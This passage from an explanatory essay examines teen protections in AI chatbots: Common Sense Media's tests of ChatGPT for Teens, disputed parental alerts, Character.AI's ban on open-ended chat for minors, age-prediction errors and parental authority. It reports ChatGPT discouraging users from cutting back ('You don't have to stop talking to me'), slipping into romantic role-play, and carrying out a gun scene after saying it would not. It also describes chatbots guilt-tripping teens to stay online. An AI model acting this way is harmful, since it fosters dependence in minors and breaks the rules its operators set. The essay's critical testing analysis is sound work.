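The share of replies naming a hotline fell most on depression, from 63% to 3%. It also fell on suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%, but rose on substance use, from 4% to 58%. Clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the advice sound, and sometimes better than before. For example, when a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked for a minimum calorie target, ChatGPT refused to give one and urged her to tell her mother.

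Another set of 168 prompts tested how ChatGPT behaves when a teenager treats it as a friend. Most replies changed little after the launch. When testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When they asked to talk all night, it agreed but noted that sleep is important. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

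ChatGPT mostly followed the ban on romance. It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch, but it sometimes played the role of a partner when the request was indirect, as when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It also said it would not play out a scene with a gun, then did so. Teenagers can also use the warmth setting that Torney and Radesky describe, which fits awkwardly with a rule against seeming to have feelings.

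Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT over a few weeks, using adults pretending to be teenagers in the San Francisco area. It did not measure how consistently different testers scored the same reply, and the underlying model may have changed, which also limits these results. Because the tests did not cover real teenagers' use, they can't show whether anyone slept better or regretted fewer evenings after August. They are better evidence that the product didn't do what parents had been told to expect. Robbie Torney, who works on AI at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that this would not be apparent to a parent. Parents who trust the alerts may supervise their children less than they did before.

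### The dispute over alerts

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts to find out what triggers an alert. They linked each account to a parent and posed as four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old girl who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, although every conversation explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

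OpenAI replied that the testing method was faulty. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement OpenAI added to its help pages only after seeing a draft of the findings. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

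OpenAI's objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. The testers received four alerts from accounts they had used for much longer, and concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. Those accounts had presumably also been linked for longer, so slow activation could explain part of the pattern. It would not explain the accounts Siegel mentions, or an alert before the launch that arrived three days after the first mention of a crisis. Common Sense Media could help settle this by publishing how long each account had been linked. Even if OpenAI is right, a girl who links her account and tells ChatGPT an hour later that she wants to die is not covered, though her parents probably think she is.

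Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. It nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections work.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use social companion apps such as Character.AI. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually. After that, teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters.

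Unlike a ban, ChatGPT for Teens depends on the chatbot following its instructions thousands of times a day, and the testers found many lapses. The companies also offer different products. If OpenAI stops ChatGPT from acting like a friend, a teenager can still use it as a tutor and an encyclopedia, whereas the characters' pretended personalities are the main reason to visit Character.AI.

But the ban also took the chats away from teenagers who were using them well. A boy who practised French with a chatbot playing a Parisian waiter lost access to it, as did teenagers who had fallen in love with a chatbot character. Mill's exception permits this sort of interference with minors, but it doesn't establish that the ban did more good than a bedtime limit and a rule against chatbots pleading with users would have done.

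Very little is known about what happened to the teenagers who lost access. Research on teenagers' Reddit posts gives reason to expect both grief and relief, since some posters grieved over restrictions and many already wanted to cut down. Some may have moved to another app, as Chinese users apparently did when their personas disappeared, or told Character.AI that they were adults. Others may have spent the time sleeping. In each case, the company would see only that a teenager had stopped chatting.

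Researchers could learn more about the ban's effects by comparing people who turned 18 in the week before it, and kept their chats, with people who turned 18 a few weeks later and lost them for a while. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so any difference in their sleep, loneliness or use of other apps would probably be due to the ban. They would learn less about its effects on 13-year-olds, who lost access for years.

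### When age prediction is wrong

All these protections require the developer to know which users are minors. The Decoder reports that about 100 million users a week are under 18, so the 12% error rate reported for OpenAI's system for identifying them in early 2026 would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. These errors would matter even more if OpenAI introduced its postponed adult mode.

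Common Sense Media's testers looked for the same error on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camp and needing a lift from their parents. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The test included too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for the system to change its estimate of a user's age. But a child who has told ChatGPT her age could reasonably assume that OpenAI would act on it.

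The opposite error is to put adults in the teenage version, which they can leave only by proving their age to an outside identity-checking service. OpenAI can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users as well as the 100 million minors, and OpenAI can either wait for strong evidence that someone is a minor or act on weaker evidence.

| OpenAI acts on | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
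|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 12 million (12%) | 9 million (1%) |
| Weaker evidence | 5 million (5%) | 45 million (5%) |

If OpenAI acted on weaker evidence, it would protect 7 million more minors but wrongly restrict 36 million more adults, or about five adults for each extra minor. Nearly a third of the people in the teenage version would then be adults, possibly including teachers who plan lessons with ChatGPT and parents who use it to check homework.

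There is a good argument for accepting this trade, because an adult who notices the mistake can correct it, while a 14-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to report it. But some adults have no suitable proof of age, and others will not want to hand over a document to keep using an account in which they have discussed their marriage or their health. The trade is easier to defend when the teenage version takes little away from adults. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT to everyone it thought was under 18, as Common Sense Media would like it to do for now, each of those 45 million adults would lose the whole product until they proved their age.

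### What Gallup's survey shows

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, done with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

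People who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. For example, moving to a new town might make a boy lonely and also lead him to talk to a chatbot.

In most countries, young people with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium in quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Given this range, one rule probably wouldn't suit teenagers everywhere, though people in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

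One survey result suggests caution in relying on young people's own accounts of what helps them. Respondents who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, and six in ten respondents often or always scrolled when lonely. Scrolling may therefore bring relief each time without lasting benefit, as companion chatbots might, but the survey can't establish this for either. It also included no one under 15, and many respondents were adults.

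### Limiting manipulation instead of closeness

Many teenagers talk to AI about their lives, so developers have to decide whether to discourage these conversations or target only the features that make them hard to leave. Zarkos (2026), in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, argues for targeting the features. He thinks protection becomes paternalistic when it treats all trust or closeness as a sign of harm. A girl who tells a chatbot that her parents are divorcing has not lost control of her choices by confiding in it. But if the chatbot says it will be lonely when she goes to bed, it is exploiting her trust, and the developer can remove that message without judging whether she should be talking to it.

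Article 14 of the European Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act addresses chatbot behaviour likely to make minors emotionally dependent, requires measures against addictive and excessive use, and by default restricts the reuse of information from a minor's earlier conversations. Zarkos compared the proposal with seven features of how people relate to chatbots and found that it directly covered four, including compulsive use and memory, and partly covered the displacement of human relationships. It did not regulate trust and closeness in themselves.

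Memory would both help the girl and deepen her attachment, as it does for the widow, and these effects can be hard to separate. Letting her turn memory on for particular subjects would protect her less than the proposed default but give her more control.

The main problem with targeting only manipulation is that a chatbot can do harm without it. Common Sense Media worries about patient, agreeable companion chatbots. A 13-year-old boy may still prefer such a companion to other boys even though it never pleads with him to stay, and a rule about manipulative design would not limit the time he spends with it. There is a case for also limiting time at his age, because he has less practice than an adult at noticing what he is missing.

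The strength of that case depends on evidence that hardly exists. Zarkos found nine sources with direct evidence about minors that met his strictest criteria, and none was a long-term study of whether chatbots cause harm. This favours measures that would do little harm if the fear turns out to be exaggerated. A teenager loses almost nothing if chatbots are banned from guilt-tripping her, and a bedtime takes away an hour of use. A ban on all conversations could be a serious loss for some teenagers.

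### When parents should decide

Parents know things about their children that developers don't. A mother can see that her son falls asleep over breakfast and has stopped going to football, while the company can see only that he is online. She also has authority over him that the company lacks, and she usually cares more about how he turns out. If he is 13, her judgement about when he has to stop using the chatbot at night should normally override his, even if he is sure he won't regret staying up.

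OpenAI's design doesn't give parents the final say over whether accounts stay linked, because a teenager can unlink their own. This suits a 17-year-old, who will soon have to manage without a parent's oversight, but makes little sense for a 13-year-old. A developer could require both parent and child to agree before a younger child's account is unlinked, and let an older teenager unlink alone after a delay.

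Parents can enforce a bedtime for chatting without reading what their teenager says. Wanting privacy is part of growing up, and it may be why some teenagers confide in chatbots. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* quotes one who said that "real people are mean and judging and AI isn't". If parents could read every conversation, a teenager might stop asking about things he is too embarrassed to raise at home, such as whether he is gay.

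The strongest reason to override a teenager's privacy is a risk to their life. Even then, a parent is not always the right person to tell. One of the invented teenagers in the alert tests lived with an abusive father, and the tester playing her wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Alerting him might put her in more danger. A better system would let teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Gallup found that lacking a trusted adult outside the family was strongly associated with having no friendships of any kind, so the teenagers who most need such a contact may have nobody to name. Their alerts would have to go to a trained crisis worker who could find out whether it was safe to call home.

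Most disagreements are less serious. A 16-year-old girl may want to talk to a chatbot about her novel until midnight on a Saturday, while her father thinks it is a waste of time. He might be right, but she isn't losing sleep before school or giving up her friends, and nothing she does that evening is hard to undo. If he simply dislikes how she spends her time, he can say so and let her decide.
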